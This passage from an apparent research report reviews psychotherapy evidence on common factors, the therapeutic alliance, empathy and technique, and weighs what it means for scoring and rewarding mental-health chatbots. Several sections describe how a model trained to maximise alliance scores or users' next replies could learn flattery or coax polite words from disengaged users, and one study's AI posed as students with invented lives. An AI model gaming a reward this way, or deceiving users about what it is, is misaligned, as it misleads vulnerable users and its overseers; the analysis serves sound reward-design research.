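In practice, such controls rarely supply all the common factors. They may have fewer sessions, therapists with less training or a less convincing explanation. If researchers fix these weaknesses, the control starts to become a real therapy. Watkins and Newbold cite a meta-analysis in which therapies clearly beat controls with a different structure, but had a negligible advantage over controls that matched them on features such as the number of sessions and the therapists' training.

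The evidence on supportive counselling is also ambiguous. It did slightly worse than other therapies in depression trials, but researchers' allegiance to the other therapy strongly influenced that difference. In psychotic disorders, supportive counselling did as well as other treatments on average, while befriending, essentially friendly company, did worse by 0.37. The befriending result could be evidence that technique matters, but the contextual model also predicts it, because befriending offers no explanation of the illness and no plan for dealing with it.

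### Why the percentages mislead

In 1992 the psychologist Michael Lambert published a pie chart that clinicians still quote. He attributed 40% of improvement to factors outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to expectation and placebo effects, and 15% to specific techniques. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that these were rough estimates based on impressions of the literature.

A 2012 meta-analysis of supportive counselling used subtraction to estimate how much different factors contribute to improvement. Suppose untreated people improve by 4 points on a questionnaire, people in counselling by 10 and people in a specialised therapy by 12. The method then attributes 4 of the 12 points to outside factors (about 33%), 6 to common factors (50%) and 2 to specific techniques (about 17%). The published estimates were 33.3%, 49.6% and 17.1%. Cuijpers, who also led the 2012 analysis, and colleagues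 warn against trusting these estimates because of researcher allegiance and the poor quality of many trials.

Better trials would not fully solve the problem, because subtraction assumes that the parts simply add together. This invented example shows what happens if they don't.

| What the client receives | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Neither a good relationship nor a technique | 2 points |
| A good relationship only | 4 points |
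| A technique only | 3 points |
| Both | 10 points |

In this example, the full treatment adds 8 points to what would have happened anyway. The technique contributes 6 of those points (75%) if we add it after the relationship, but only 1 point (about 13%) if we start with it. Neither figure is the true share, because most of the benefit comes from combining the two. McAleavey and Castonguay (2015), in *The Process of Change in Psychotherapy*, suggest that the distinction between common and unique factors may itself be a false dichotomy, because neither can exist without the other. For example, a therapist needs a treatment in order to build agreement about it.

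Percentages of variance, such as the 8% for the alliance, have a different limitation, which is that they depend on how much the factor varies between clients. In a simple model,

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma_A^2}{b^2\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained, $b$ is the change in outcome for each extra point of alliance, $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of alliance scores and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance in outcome from everything else. Suppose $R^2$ is 8%. In a group of clients whose alliance scores had half the standard deviation, it would fall to about 2%, although $b$ had not changed. If every client had an equally good alliance, it would be zero, even if nobody could recover without one.

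A rubric weight needs to reflect how much better off the person would be if the reply had a given quality. We can't get that from Lambert's chart or the 8% figure. Copying 30% and 15% into a rubric as weights of 0.30 for warmth and 0.15 for technique would make guesswork look precise.

The weighted rubric in the first section also assumes that qualities add up. In the invented example, the relationship alone adds 2 points and the technique alone adds 1, so a rubric with those weights would value the combination at 3 points instead of 8. Therapy researchers often make the same simplification. For example, *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* assumes that the effects of a treatment's components add up when it estimates the effect of each one. *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* tested whether components strengthen or weaken each other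 and found no such interactions, but had too little data to rule them out.

### Which common factors can an AI system supply?

A chatbot can offer a plausible explanation of someone's distress and suggest a healthy action. The Japanese trial suggests that software can help people this way without a therapist. It is less clear whether a chatbot can provide the kind of relationship a therapist does.

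A chatbot's lack of a body may be an obstacle. Koole and Tschacher (2016), in *Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, describe how clients' and therapists' movements, vocal pitch and even skin conductance become synchronized. They propose that this synchrony helps build the alliance. Their model is still a theory, but if it is right, a text-only chatbot lacks part of what makes the relationship work.

Another obstacle may be that people value the same words less when they believe a machine wrote them. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) reports nine experiments in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about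 the participant and sharing their feelings.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar penalty in students' text exchanges. On a nine-point scale, students felt less close to a partner labelled as AI (3.72) than to one labelled as human (4.17), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They still grew closer to the AI-labelled partner during the exchange. When all partners were labelled as human, students who discussed personal topics felt closer to the AI than to real people, apparently because the AI revealed more about itself. But it did so by posing as students with invented lives, so an honest chatbot could not create closeness in the same way.

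Other results suggest a smaller penalty. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate relationship advice written for someone else. Raters preferred the AI-written advice whichever label it had. In the first experiment, it averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label, and the overall effect of the label did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. The researchers had chosen the most human-sounding texts, and they excluded 288 of 931 participants for misremembering the instructions. Judging advice for a stranger is also different from receiving it when upset.

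People's choices can also differ from their ratings. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between honestly labelled replies from a human and an AI. In three experiments with imagined situations, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher. The difference in ratings was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when the human replies came from undergraduate assistants, but about 0.2 points when they came from crisis responders and other people whose replies had already earned high ratings.

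These experiments measured how people felt about a reply shortly after reading it, not whether they were better off weeks later. But they also reveal a problem with scoring only a reply's words. Raters who don't know an AI wrote it may overrate a phrase like "I feel your pain", which users may value less because they know they are talking to a machine.

Giotakos is more optimistic about building common factors into AI therapy, but the review's evidence is thin. Its list of common factors studied in AI therapy includes users' age, education and dropout rates, none of which a chatbot supplies. Giotakos also acknowledges that the studies are few and that several lack a proper control group. The proposal that more common factors would make AI therapy more effective is therefore still a hypothesis.

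### Neither warmth alone nor technique alone

A rubric that rewarded only warmth would give reply R full marks. It would have little support even if Wampold turned out to be right, because the contextual model also requires an explanation and healthy action. If the rubric rewarded only technique, it would favour Q or P even when the person felt too misunderstood to consider the question or try the suggestion. Component studies are too weak to justify ignoring warmth, and even a technique with a specific effect can't help someone who won't use it.

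Alternatively, some criteria could depend on others. A rubric could give credit for suggesting a walk with a friend only if the reply also showed an understanding of why the person was upset. But it should not require every reply to contain sympathy, an explanation and a task. Someone whose partner left on Sunday may need only R at first, and may want help with the belief or the lonely evenings a few messages later. So it makes more sense to judge the balance of warmth and technique over a conversation than in each reply.

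## Does a good alliance cause improvement, and could it serve as a reward?

A good alliance probably causes some improvement, but nobody knows how much. This matters because training a model to raise alliance scores would help users only if the alliance itself helps them. Easy-going people might rate their helpers highly and also recover quickly, whoever helps them. If that explained the whole correlation between alliance and improvement, training could raise the scores without helping anyone.

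### What the alliance is

In the 1970s the psychologist Edward Bordin divided the alliance into three parts: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and a personal bond. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire that clients fill in after a session. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a common short version with 12 statements, four for each part, which clients rate from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always). The table paraphrases a typical statement for each part and applies it to the person whose partner left on Sunday.

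| Part | Typical statement | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | We agree on what I need to work on. | Both want to make the evenings less lonely. |
| Tasks | What we do here will help me change. | The person sees why it might help to question the word "always". |
| Bond | My therapist cares how I am. | The person trusts that the question is kindly meant. |

In *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) argue that no single response can count as "the alliance", although an exchange can strengthen or damage it. They give the example of a client with an anxiety disorder who calls his thought diary silly. The therapist agrees that it is hard work and asks what bothers him about it. The client admits that he is afraid to look honestly at his wilder younger self, and he and the therapist discuss how to go on. As this example suggests, agreement on goals and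 tasks often comes from negotiation, and a therapist doesn't have to accept whatever the client proposes.

The studies in the 2018 meta-analysis used 39 different instruments to measure the alliance, and the best-established ones share less than half their variance.

### How closely alliance and outcome go together

The correlation of 0.278 in the first section comes from the 2018 meta-analysis. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.256 to 0.299, and only 2% of the 295 samples had a negative correlation. The link was about as strong in CBT as in psychodynamic or person-centred therapies, but weaker in treatment for substance use and eating disorders.

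The correlation was almost the same, at 0.275, in 23 samples of people who had therapy over the internet or by phone, most of whom followed an online CBT course. *Responsible Relations* (Van Lotringen, Jeken and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies of therapy by text. Clients rated the alliance at 5.66 out of 7 on average, and eight of the ten studies that correlated it with outcome found a significant association. But nearly all the therapists wrote delayed messages, mainly feedback on exercises, which is quite different from a live chat.

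The evidence for depression is less consistent. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* (Wehmann, Köhnen and colleagues, 2020) found that only 8 of 98 trials had measured the alliance. Five of those related it to outcome, with mixed results. One of the eight tested an online program with no therapist. The 2018 meta-analysis lists a correlation of 0.42 for that trial of 62 people, so people can apparently feel something like an alliance with software.

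### Which comes first?

A correlation of 0.278 could also arise because people who are already getting better think more kindly of their therapist. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they measured it near the end, after many clients had improved. This difference fits that explanation, but it could also arise because two measures taken close together usually correlate more strongly.

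Clients' characteristics might also explain the correlation between alliance and outcome. In 66 studies, researchers calculated the correlation both with and without adjusting for characteristics such as how ill clients were at the start. The adjustment lowered it only from 0.25 to 0.22, which was not a significant change. This is evidence that the characteristics they adjusted for don't explain most of the correlation, but characteristics they didn't measure still could.

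A better test follows the same client from session to session. Suppose Ann usually rates her alliance with her therapist a 5 and recovers, while Ben usually rates his a 3 and doesn't. Comparing them doesn't show whether a better alliance would help Ben. To find that out, we need to check whether Ben feels better after sessions in which he rated the alliance higher than usual.

Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this with 17 sets of data covering 5,350 people in their first seven sessions. In simplified form, their model was

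$$S_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_t + \beta_2 S_t + \varepsilon$$

where $A_t$ is the alliance at session $t$, $S_t$ is the severity of symptoms at that session, and $\varepsilon$ is everything the model leaves out. Both measures are in standard deviations from the client's own average, so stable differences between Ann and Ben drop out. Including $S_t$ takes account of how the client already felt before the session.

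When the alliance was one standard deviation better than usual for a client, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower than usual ($\beta_1 = -0.065$). Worse symptoms before a session also predicted a weaker alliance after it, with a coefficient of −0.148. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly, because the first covered about a week and the second about 50 minutes. The team describes an upward spiral in which feeling better and working well together reinforce each other.

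In the same data, early alliance and final symptoms correlated at −0.274 across clients. The session-to-session effect looks tiny by comparison, although small weekly effects could add up over a course of treatment. It was also weaker in people with more severe symptoms, who may need help most. Because clients reported both the alliance and their symptoms, a good mood could have improved both ratings.

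Other research is mixed. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a systematic review, found that most studies linked a better alliance to improvement, but that recent studies with the most frequent ratings found no effect on symptoms. In three studies, the link was fully explained by whether clients did their exposure exercises. A good alliance may therefore help in OCD mainly by making people more willing to do these difficult exercises, in which case a pleasant conversation without the exercises would achieve little.

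A recent trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026), comes closer to AI support. Among 86 people who received feedback during an online course, a stronger alliance predicted less anxiety in the next phase of treatment, while anxiety did not predict later alliance. This supports the idea that a good alliance causes improvement, but the analysis was exploratory and compared people with each other, so it has the Ann and Ben problem.

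### Can a helper improve the alliance and the outcome?

Training a model changes the helper, not the users, so the most relevant part of the correlation between alliance and improvement is the part therapists contribute. Researchers can estimate this when each therapist sees several clients, because a therapist's average alliance rating depends less on any one client's personality.

*Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) pooled such studies after earlier work had given mixed results. Flückiger and colleagues' 2024 overview cites this meta-analysis as evidence that therapists who form better alliances on average also have somewhat better outcomes. In contrast, *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found that therapists who received high ratings from several young clients were no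 more likely to have clients who did well. Clients were more likely to do well if they reported a stronger alliance than the same therapist's other clients did, which could reflect a good match or simply the client's outlook.

An experiment would be more convincing. Telling therapists to form a bad alliance would be unethical, so researchers can instead train some therapists to form better ones. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* (Lindqvist Bagge, Holmqvist and colleagues, 2024) describes three such studies. In two of them, training improved the alliance but not clients' outcomes. In the third, clients' symptoms fell when supervisors focused on the alliance.

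In the two studies with disappointing results, alliance scores rose but outcomes did not improve, which should worry anyone who plans to use the alliance as a reward. These results are weak evidence, though, partly because one of the studies had only five therapists. Even if the whole correlation between alliance and outcome were causal, training that raised the alliance by half a standard deviation would improve outcomes by only about 0.14 standard deviations, and detecting that would take roughly 800 clients per group.

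### Whose rating counts?

Clients, therapists and outside observers can all rate the alliance, and their ratings predict outcome about equally well. In the 2018 meta-analysis the correlations were 0.25 for clients and 0.22 for both therapists and observers. However, the three groups often see the alliance differently.

In Li and colleagues' data, counsellors' ratings correlated with their clients' at only 0.30 for both goals and tasks, and 0.22 for bond. In the youth study, therapists who generally reported strong alliances were no more likely to receive high ratings from their clients (a correlation of −0.01). *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, a study of client–therapist pairs in the Philippines, found that changes in one person's alliance rating predicted some of that person's later judgements but none of the other person's. A client's rating may therefore partly measure how that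 client tends to see things.

A developer who uses the alliance as a reward has to choose between these views. An LLM judge reading the conversation rates it as an observer would, while a user who answers a short questionnaire rates it as a client would. If the two disagree, the user's rating seems the better target, since agreement on goals and tasks means little if the user doesn't feel it. But it would still measure what users like, and its link to what helps them is modest.

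### When the client is annoyed

An alliance rupture is a breakdown in the bond or collaboration between therapist and client. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* distinguishes withdrawal, when the client pulls back, from confrontation, when the client objects. To repair a rupture, a therapist invites the client to talk about the problem, takes their view seriously and accepts some of the responsibility. The therapist can also explain the reason for a task or agree on a different one, as *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* describes.

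Reply Q in the first section, which asks whether anyone has ever stayed, could easily cause a rupture. The person might answer that they didn't come here for an argument. The chatbot could admit that the question sounded like a challenge and ask whether they would rather talk about Sunday. If that went well, the person might trust it more than before and return to the question later.

*Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* reports two meta-analyses in which resolving ruptures correlated with better outcomes, at 0.24 (3 studies, 148 people) and 0.29 (11 studies, 1,314 people). The second estimate has a wide range, from 0.10 to 0.47. These correlations don't justify provoking clients, because successful repair could be a sign of a skilled therapist or a forgiving client. A later meta-analysis found that training therapists in repair did not significantly benefit clients.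 There is even less evidence on ruptures themselves. In *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) found only four publications that had measured them directly and met the other criteria.

Still, a good course of help can include moments the client dislikes. If a reward scored each reply by the user's next message, Q would lose points for the annoyance, and the later repair would never count in its favour. The model would learn to avoid any question that might irritate someone.

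Clients can also hide a rupture out of politeness. In their session-by-session analysis, Flückiger and colleagues warn that some clients give socially desirable ratings and hesitate to report problems with their therapist. They also cite a study of panic disorder in which the alliance rose during sessions and fell again between them, so a rating taken straight after a conversation may be higher than one taken the next day.

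### Estimating the alliance from a transcript

Chatbot users would rarely fill in 12 questions after a conversation, so a developer would need to estimate their answers. CARE is the most direct attempt to do this so far. Li and colleagues started with 793 text counselling sessions between professional counsellors and 82 clients on a Chinese platform. The client rated the alliance after each 50-minute session.

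The team then used GPT-4o to draft an explanation for each rating, based on the session and the client's actual score. One of two licensed counselling experts checked and revised each draft. With 12 ratings per session, this produced 9,516 explanations. The team trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to produce both the rating and the explanation from a session, and tested it on clients whose sessions were not in the training data. The table shows how closely different predictions matched the clients' own ratings.

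| Source of the rating | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own counsellor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without extra training | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Llama trained on ratings only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| CARE (trained on ratings and reasons) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

CARE predicted clients' ratings better than their counsellors did just after a 50-minute session. Its lead over the general models was small for tasks, and newer general models might do better still. CARE's reported accuracy may also be slightly too high, because the team used the same clients to choose the best version of each trained model and to measure its accuracy.

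CARE ranks sessions better than it predicts exact scores. For goals, its mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings) was 1.00, compared with about 1.04 for guessing the average rating every time. A reward depends mostly on ranking, so this weakness doesn't rule CARE out. A more serious limitation is that the correlations combine sessions from different clients, so they don't show whether CARE can rank sessions from the same client. Ranking those sessions is closer to choosing between replies to one person.

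CARE's mistakes are also worrying because a model trained to maximise its scores might learn to elicit polite words from users who had already lost interest. One client arrived ten minutes late, apologised, thanked the counsellor for waiting and later stopped responding. CARE predicted a bond score of 4.25 because both sides had been polite, but the client gave 1.25. Another client mentioned that counselling had helped and then gave minimal answers. CARE predicted a task score of 4.0, but the client gave 1.0.

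Li and colleagues also used CARE to look for patterns in 300 other sessions. Alliance scores tended to be lower when clients reacted badly to support and higher when they reacted well to being challenged. Reacting well to support had no significant link with the alliance. This suggests that good timing matters more than constant sympathy, but the alliance scores were CARE's predictions, so the pattern could partly reflect how CARE scores sessions. Li and colleagues did not test whether CARE's scores predict clients' later improvement.

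### What a reward might gain

Suppose a model writes 16 replies to the same message and the developer keeps the one with the best alliance score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 will be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying this by the correlation between alliance and outcome gives the expected gain in outcome:

$$r \times E[\max(z_1,\dots,z_{16})] \approx 0.278 \times 1.77 \approx 0.49$$

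Here each $z$ is one reply's alliance score in standard deviations from the average, and $E[\max]$ is the expected value of the highest score. A gain of 0.49 would be nearly twice the threshold of 0.25 for a clinically relevant effect, and more than three times CBT's average lead over other therapies. Choosing one reply out of 16 almost certainly can't do that much good, so some of the assumptions must be wrong.

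The calculation assumes that the developer knows the true alliance. If a judge's scores correlate with it at about 0.5, as CARE's do, and the judge's errors are unrelated to outcome, the gain halves. The correlation of 0.278 describes differences between people, so the session-to-session coefficient of 0.065 is a better guide to what happens when the same person has a better or worse exchange. The table shows how much difference using it instead makes.

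| Link between alliance and outcome | Alliance known exactly | Alliance estimated about as well as by CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Between people (0.278) | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Same person, session to session (0.065) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| No causal effect | 0 | 0 |

Even 0.06 may be too high. The figures in the middle row are in units of a person's own variation over time, which is usually smaller than the differences between people. They also come from whole sessions, and 16 replies by one model to one message probably differ far less in their effect on the alliance than 16 sessions do. If the replies varied only a tenth as much, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large.

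The calculation also assumes that the link between alliance and outcome holds for replies chosen because they score highly. The therapists in the studies were trying to help, and nobody had selected their words to maximise a rating. The best-scoring reply of 16 might be the most flattering one, and for such replies the link could disappear or reverse.

For these reasons, the alliance looks like a poor choice for the main reward, but it could be useful as a warning sign. The 2018 meta-analysis recommends that therapists regularly ask clients about the alliance, partly to notice when progress is unsatisfactory. A chatbot could occasionally ask whether the conversation is dealing with what the person wants and whether its suggestions seem workable. A low rating would be a reason for the chatbot to change its approach with that person, and the developer wouldn't need to train the model to maximize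 the ratings.

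## Can anyone tell from the words alone whether a response will help?

Readers of a therapy transcript can recognise an open question or a cognitive technique fairly reliably, but such features predict improvement only weakly. A useful rubric has to score features that raters can recognise and that also predict improvement. Giving a reply points for naming the user's feelings, for example, rests on the assumption that people whose feelings are named do better. Therapy researchers have tested many such assumptions by scoring recorded sessions and comparing the scores with clients' later symptoms.

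### Following the manual, and doing it well

Researchers often rate therapists on adherence, meaning how closely they follow the treatment's prescribed methods, and competence, meaning how skilfully they use them. Observers listen to sessions and fill in a scale. One widely used scale for cognitive therapy works much like a rubric, covering feedback, understanding, collaboration, focus on thoughts and strategy for change.

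*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, Derubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies that compared ratings of therapists' adherence or competence with outcome. The average correlation was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Even a true correlation of 0.07 would explain only about 0.5% of the variance in outcome. The results varied so much between studies that Webb and colleagues advise caution about the averages.

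Competence looks more important in some settings. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites a meta-analysis limited to CBT, in which competence correlated with outcome at 0.38 for depression and 0.24 for mixed disorders. The evidence for adherence is weaker. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reports that adherence had a statistically significant but tiny effect in therapy for children and adolescents ($d = 0.096$).

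The link between competence and outcomes may also appear mainly at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study of CBT in which the most competent 10% of therapists had better results and the least competent 10% had the worst, but outcomes did not rise steadily with competence. A competence scale with this pattern could help a developer catch very bad replies. It would be less useful for choosing between two decent ones, which is most of what a reward model does once the chatbot is reasonably good.

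Webb and colleagues suggest that the averages are low because adherence and competence may matter little in the treatments they reviewed. Miller (2010), a critic of matching specific treatments to specific disorders, welcomed the result as evidence against that approach. But researchers usually train and supervise the therapists in a trial, so the therapists' scores may differ too little to reveal an effect. The ratings are also noisy, because a difficult client can make a good therapist look clumsy, and observers need several sessions to rate competence reliably.

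Therapists also adapt to their clients, which can hide a technique's effect. Suppose each use of a technique adds 1 point of improvement. Client A would improve by 8 points without it, so the therapist uses it twice. Client B would improve by only 4, so the therapist uses it six times. Both improve by 10 points. The technique helped both clients and accounted for most of B's improvement, but the amount used has no correlation with outcome.

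Averages can also hide an effect that occurs in only some patients. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* (Huibers, Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues, 2021) discusses the idea that some people recover and others stay ill whatever the therapist does, so the quality of therapy matters only for those in between. In an online CBT trial, following the programme more closely was linked to better results only among people with a moderate prognosis.

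If the average correlations are low because therapists adapt to their clients or because clients' prognoses differ, the averages may understate how well techniques work. But the right amount of a technique would still depend on the client, and a criterion that only counts techniques would not account for that.

### Empathy depends on who rates it

Empathy has a better record. In 2018, Robert Elliott and colleagues pooled 82 samples with more than 6,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and outcome, about the same as for the alliance. Most of that evidence comes from clients' ratings of empathy, which often disagree with observers' ratings. *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, by Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, cites two meta-analyses of observer ratings that found no significant link between empathy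 and symptom reduction. So clients' ratings seem to predict outcome better than observers' ratings do, but a person reading a transcript cannot supply them.

Liu, Coyne and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in CBT for generalised anxiety disorder. When clients felt more understood than before, their symptoms tended to fall by the next session. The empathy therapists offered seemed instead to follow earlier improvement.

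Zhang and colleagues analysed 2,974 recorded sessions from a US university counselling centre, where 48 therapists saw 610 clients. Software transcribed the sessions, labelled 845,953 therapist statements and gave each session an empathy score from 1 to 5. The team compared the labels and empathy scores with clients' distress at the last session, after adjusting for distress at the start.

The empathy score had no significant link with outcome. Therapists who asked more open questions had clients who finished slightly less distressed, by 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the therapists' use of such questions. The figure for reflections, in which the therapist restates or builds on what the client said, was 0.09. These differences are small compared with clients' average improvement of 0.93 standard deviations. Among clients of the same therapist, those who received more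 open questions or reflections did no better.

The failure to find a link with empathy isn't conclusive. Most sessions scored close to the average of 3.86, which makes a link hard to detect, and the software got about 30% of words wrong. Four of the researchers also own shares in a company that develops automatic ratings of therapy.

The type of reflection may matter too, since the link came mainly from reflections that added meaning, and paraphrase alone showed no significant association. Reply R in the first section ("on top of the hurt you're blaming yourself for it") adds some meaning, so it might be the better type. Reply Q's "Is there anyone who has stayed?" would not count as an open question because the person could answer yes or no, while "Who has stayed?" would count. This difference in grammar seems unlikely to change how much the question helps.

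Elliott's team later pooled studies of reflections with 2,710 clients in total and found no association with outcome (*Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, 2023). They argue that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client's response are critical. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their own result differs because most of the pooled studies dealt with substance use or unprotected sex, whereas their clients mainly had anxiety, depression and academic stress.

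More empathy can even make therapy worse. Nook and Zaki (2026), in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, divide empathy into sharing someone's feelings, working out what they think and feel, and wanting to improve their wellbeing. They argue that therapists need to hold back from sharing clients' feelings during exposure therapy. A therapist who shares too much of a client's anxiety may offer reassurance to relieve it, and the client then learns that they can't cope alone. Therapists who describe themselves as more empathic also tend to carry out exposure less well.

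A chatbot could make the same mistake with someone who asks for the fifth time whether the stove is off. A warm, reassuring answer might score well on an empathy scale but strengthen the compulsion.

### What went with improvement in 90,000 text sessions

In most therapy, a transcript leaves out tone of voice and facial expression. In therapy by text, it leaves out nothing the client and therapist said to each other, because they typed it all. One of the largest studies of therapists' words, published by Ewbank and colleagues in 2019, covered 90,934 typed sessions of internet-based CBT with about 17,000 patients.

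The American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes* describes a study in which people sorted what therapists wrote in nearly 300 sessions into 24 categories. A deep learning model learned from these examples and labelled the remaining sessions. The researchers then compared how much of each category patients received with whether they reliably improved, meaning that their symptoms fell by more than measurement error would explain. They also looked at whether patients stayed engaged with treatment.

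Patients who received more CBT techniques were more likely to improve, and Huibers and colleagues single out techniques aimed at producing change. Patients whose therapists wrote more about matters unrelated to therapy were less likely to improve or stay engaged. Some of this content is useful, as Giotakos notes of greetings, but too much can hinder therapy. Nook and Zaki list the study among those that link high empathy from professionals to worse outcomes. In this setting, expressions of empathy were not a reliable sign of good help, though a simple rubric would treat them as one.

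None of these links shows what caused the improvement. A therapist may express more sympathy because the patient has had a terrible week, and that patient may be less likely to recover for reasons unrelated to the sympathy. Small talk may fill sessions in which a patient hasn't done the exercises or doesn't want to discuss them. In a companion study, patients who wrote about wanting or intending to change were more likely to improve. CBT is probably also easier to deliver to such patients, so their motivation could explain both the therapist's use of the techniques and the recovery.

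Huibers and colleagues add that counting techniques doesn't show whether the therapist used them appropriately. To find out whether the words matter, researchers would have to vary them at random, for example by randomly prompting therapists to use more of one technique.

### Words predict satisfaction better than recovery

*Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* also used software to measure the content of text counselling, and compared it with three outcomes. The multiple $R$ in the table is the correlation between the actual outcome and the best prediction from all the content measures together, and the last column is its square.

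| Result | Multiple $R$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Client's satisfaction | 0.46 | 21% |
| Client's engagement | 0.43 | 18% |
| Change in depression score | 0.13 | 2% |

The content of the conversations was about twelve times as informative about satisfaction as about recovery from depression. This may be partly because changes in symptoms are hard to measure precisely and depend on the rest of a person's life. But a developer would face the same difficulty, so a reward model trained on transcripts would probably learn to predict what users like much sooner than what helps them.

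The Psychologist describes a smaller example in which therapists, after training, talked more with clients about the therapy itself. In sessions with more of this talk, clients reported more progress and tended to report more improvement in their relationships, but their scores on a depression questionnaire did not improve more.

Researchers have also asked clients about individual moments in therapy, which are closer in size to a chatbot's reply. The British Psychological Society's *These are the therapist behaviours that are helpful or harmful* describes research in which clients turned a dial to rate parts of their therapy and then explained their highest and lowest ratings. The helpful moments included listening, empathy, praise, concrete strategies for everyday life, and connections between events and symptoms. The ratings are evidence that people value more than warmth, but they measure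 approval, and nobody checked whether the highest-rated moments led to recovery.

### What clients say next

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate individual turns in 1,573 sessions from a commercial collection of therapy transcripts. The model rated each therapist turn for empathy and exploration (asking about the client's experience). It rated each client turn for how personal the disclosure was and how strongly the client expressed nine emotions. It also rated the rapport in each session, using four questions about the bond from an alliance questionnaire for observers.

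The table shows how the therapist's turn related to the client's next turn. The figures are standardised, so 0.118 means that when a therapist's empathy was one standard deviation higher, the client expressed 0.118 standard deviations more sadness, anxiety, fear or depression in the next turn.

| Therapist's turn | Personal disclosure | Sadness, anxiety, fear and depression | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
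| More empathy | 0.086 | 0.118 | −0.037 |
| More exploration | 0.086 | 0.078 | −0.041 |

Rapport in the previous session was almost unrelated to disclosure (−0.003). Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's ratings reflected how rapport looked to an outsider rather than how it felt to the client.

Clients apparently talked a little more openly about painful things after an empathic or curious turn, which can be a good sign in therapy. But they also sounded sadder and less cheerful, so a reward based on the user's next message would penalise empathy and exploration as well as challenging questions like Q.

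All the associations are small, with the largest corresponding to about 1.4% of variance. They also may not be causal, because the analysis did not adjust for what the client had said just before the therapist spoke. For example, a client who has begun to describe a bereavement is likely to receive sympathy and to keep talking about the bereavement, whether or not the sympathy has any effect.

The study also included no symptom outcomes, so it can't show whether clients who disclosed more got better. It covered only 37 clients, and the collection is mostly Western. The team tested the model's ratings against those of trained students, not clinicians. Agreement was respectable, with ICCs between 0.60 and 0.81, but these figures describe ratings averaged over several students. For rapport, six students reached 0.72 as a group, which corresponds to a reliability for a single student of

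$$\frac{0.72}{6 - 5 \times 0.72} = 0.30$$

Until someone shows that the ratings predict meaningful change in clients, Chen and colleagues recommend using them for research only.

### Are therapists good judges of what helps?

According to Nook and Zaki's summary of research by Wampold and others, the choice of therapist affects results more than the choice of therapy. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy reports that few therapists are effective with every kind of problem, and that about 4% are uniformly ineffective or harmful. A therapist may do well with depression and badly with substance use, so even an excellent record in one area doesn't make someone a good judge of every reply.

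Experience is a poor guide to which therapists are better. In a 2016 study of 170 therapists, followed for almost five years on average, Simon Goldberg and colleagues found that clients' outcomes became very slightly worse as their therapists gained experience. One likely reason is that therapists rarely get clear feedback. Clients who do badly may just stop coming, and those who do well might have recovered anyway.

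Therapists also struggle to see when therapy is failing. In a 2005 study, Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict which of 550 clients would end treatment worse than they began. The therapists named three clients, but 40 got worse, including only one of those three. The therapists had spent hours with these people and could see and hear them, whereas an expert who grades a chatbot's reply usually sees one short exchange with a stranger. Experts may still be able to compare two replies, which is easier than forecasting, but we shouldn't assume their comparisons predict outcomes until someone has tested them.

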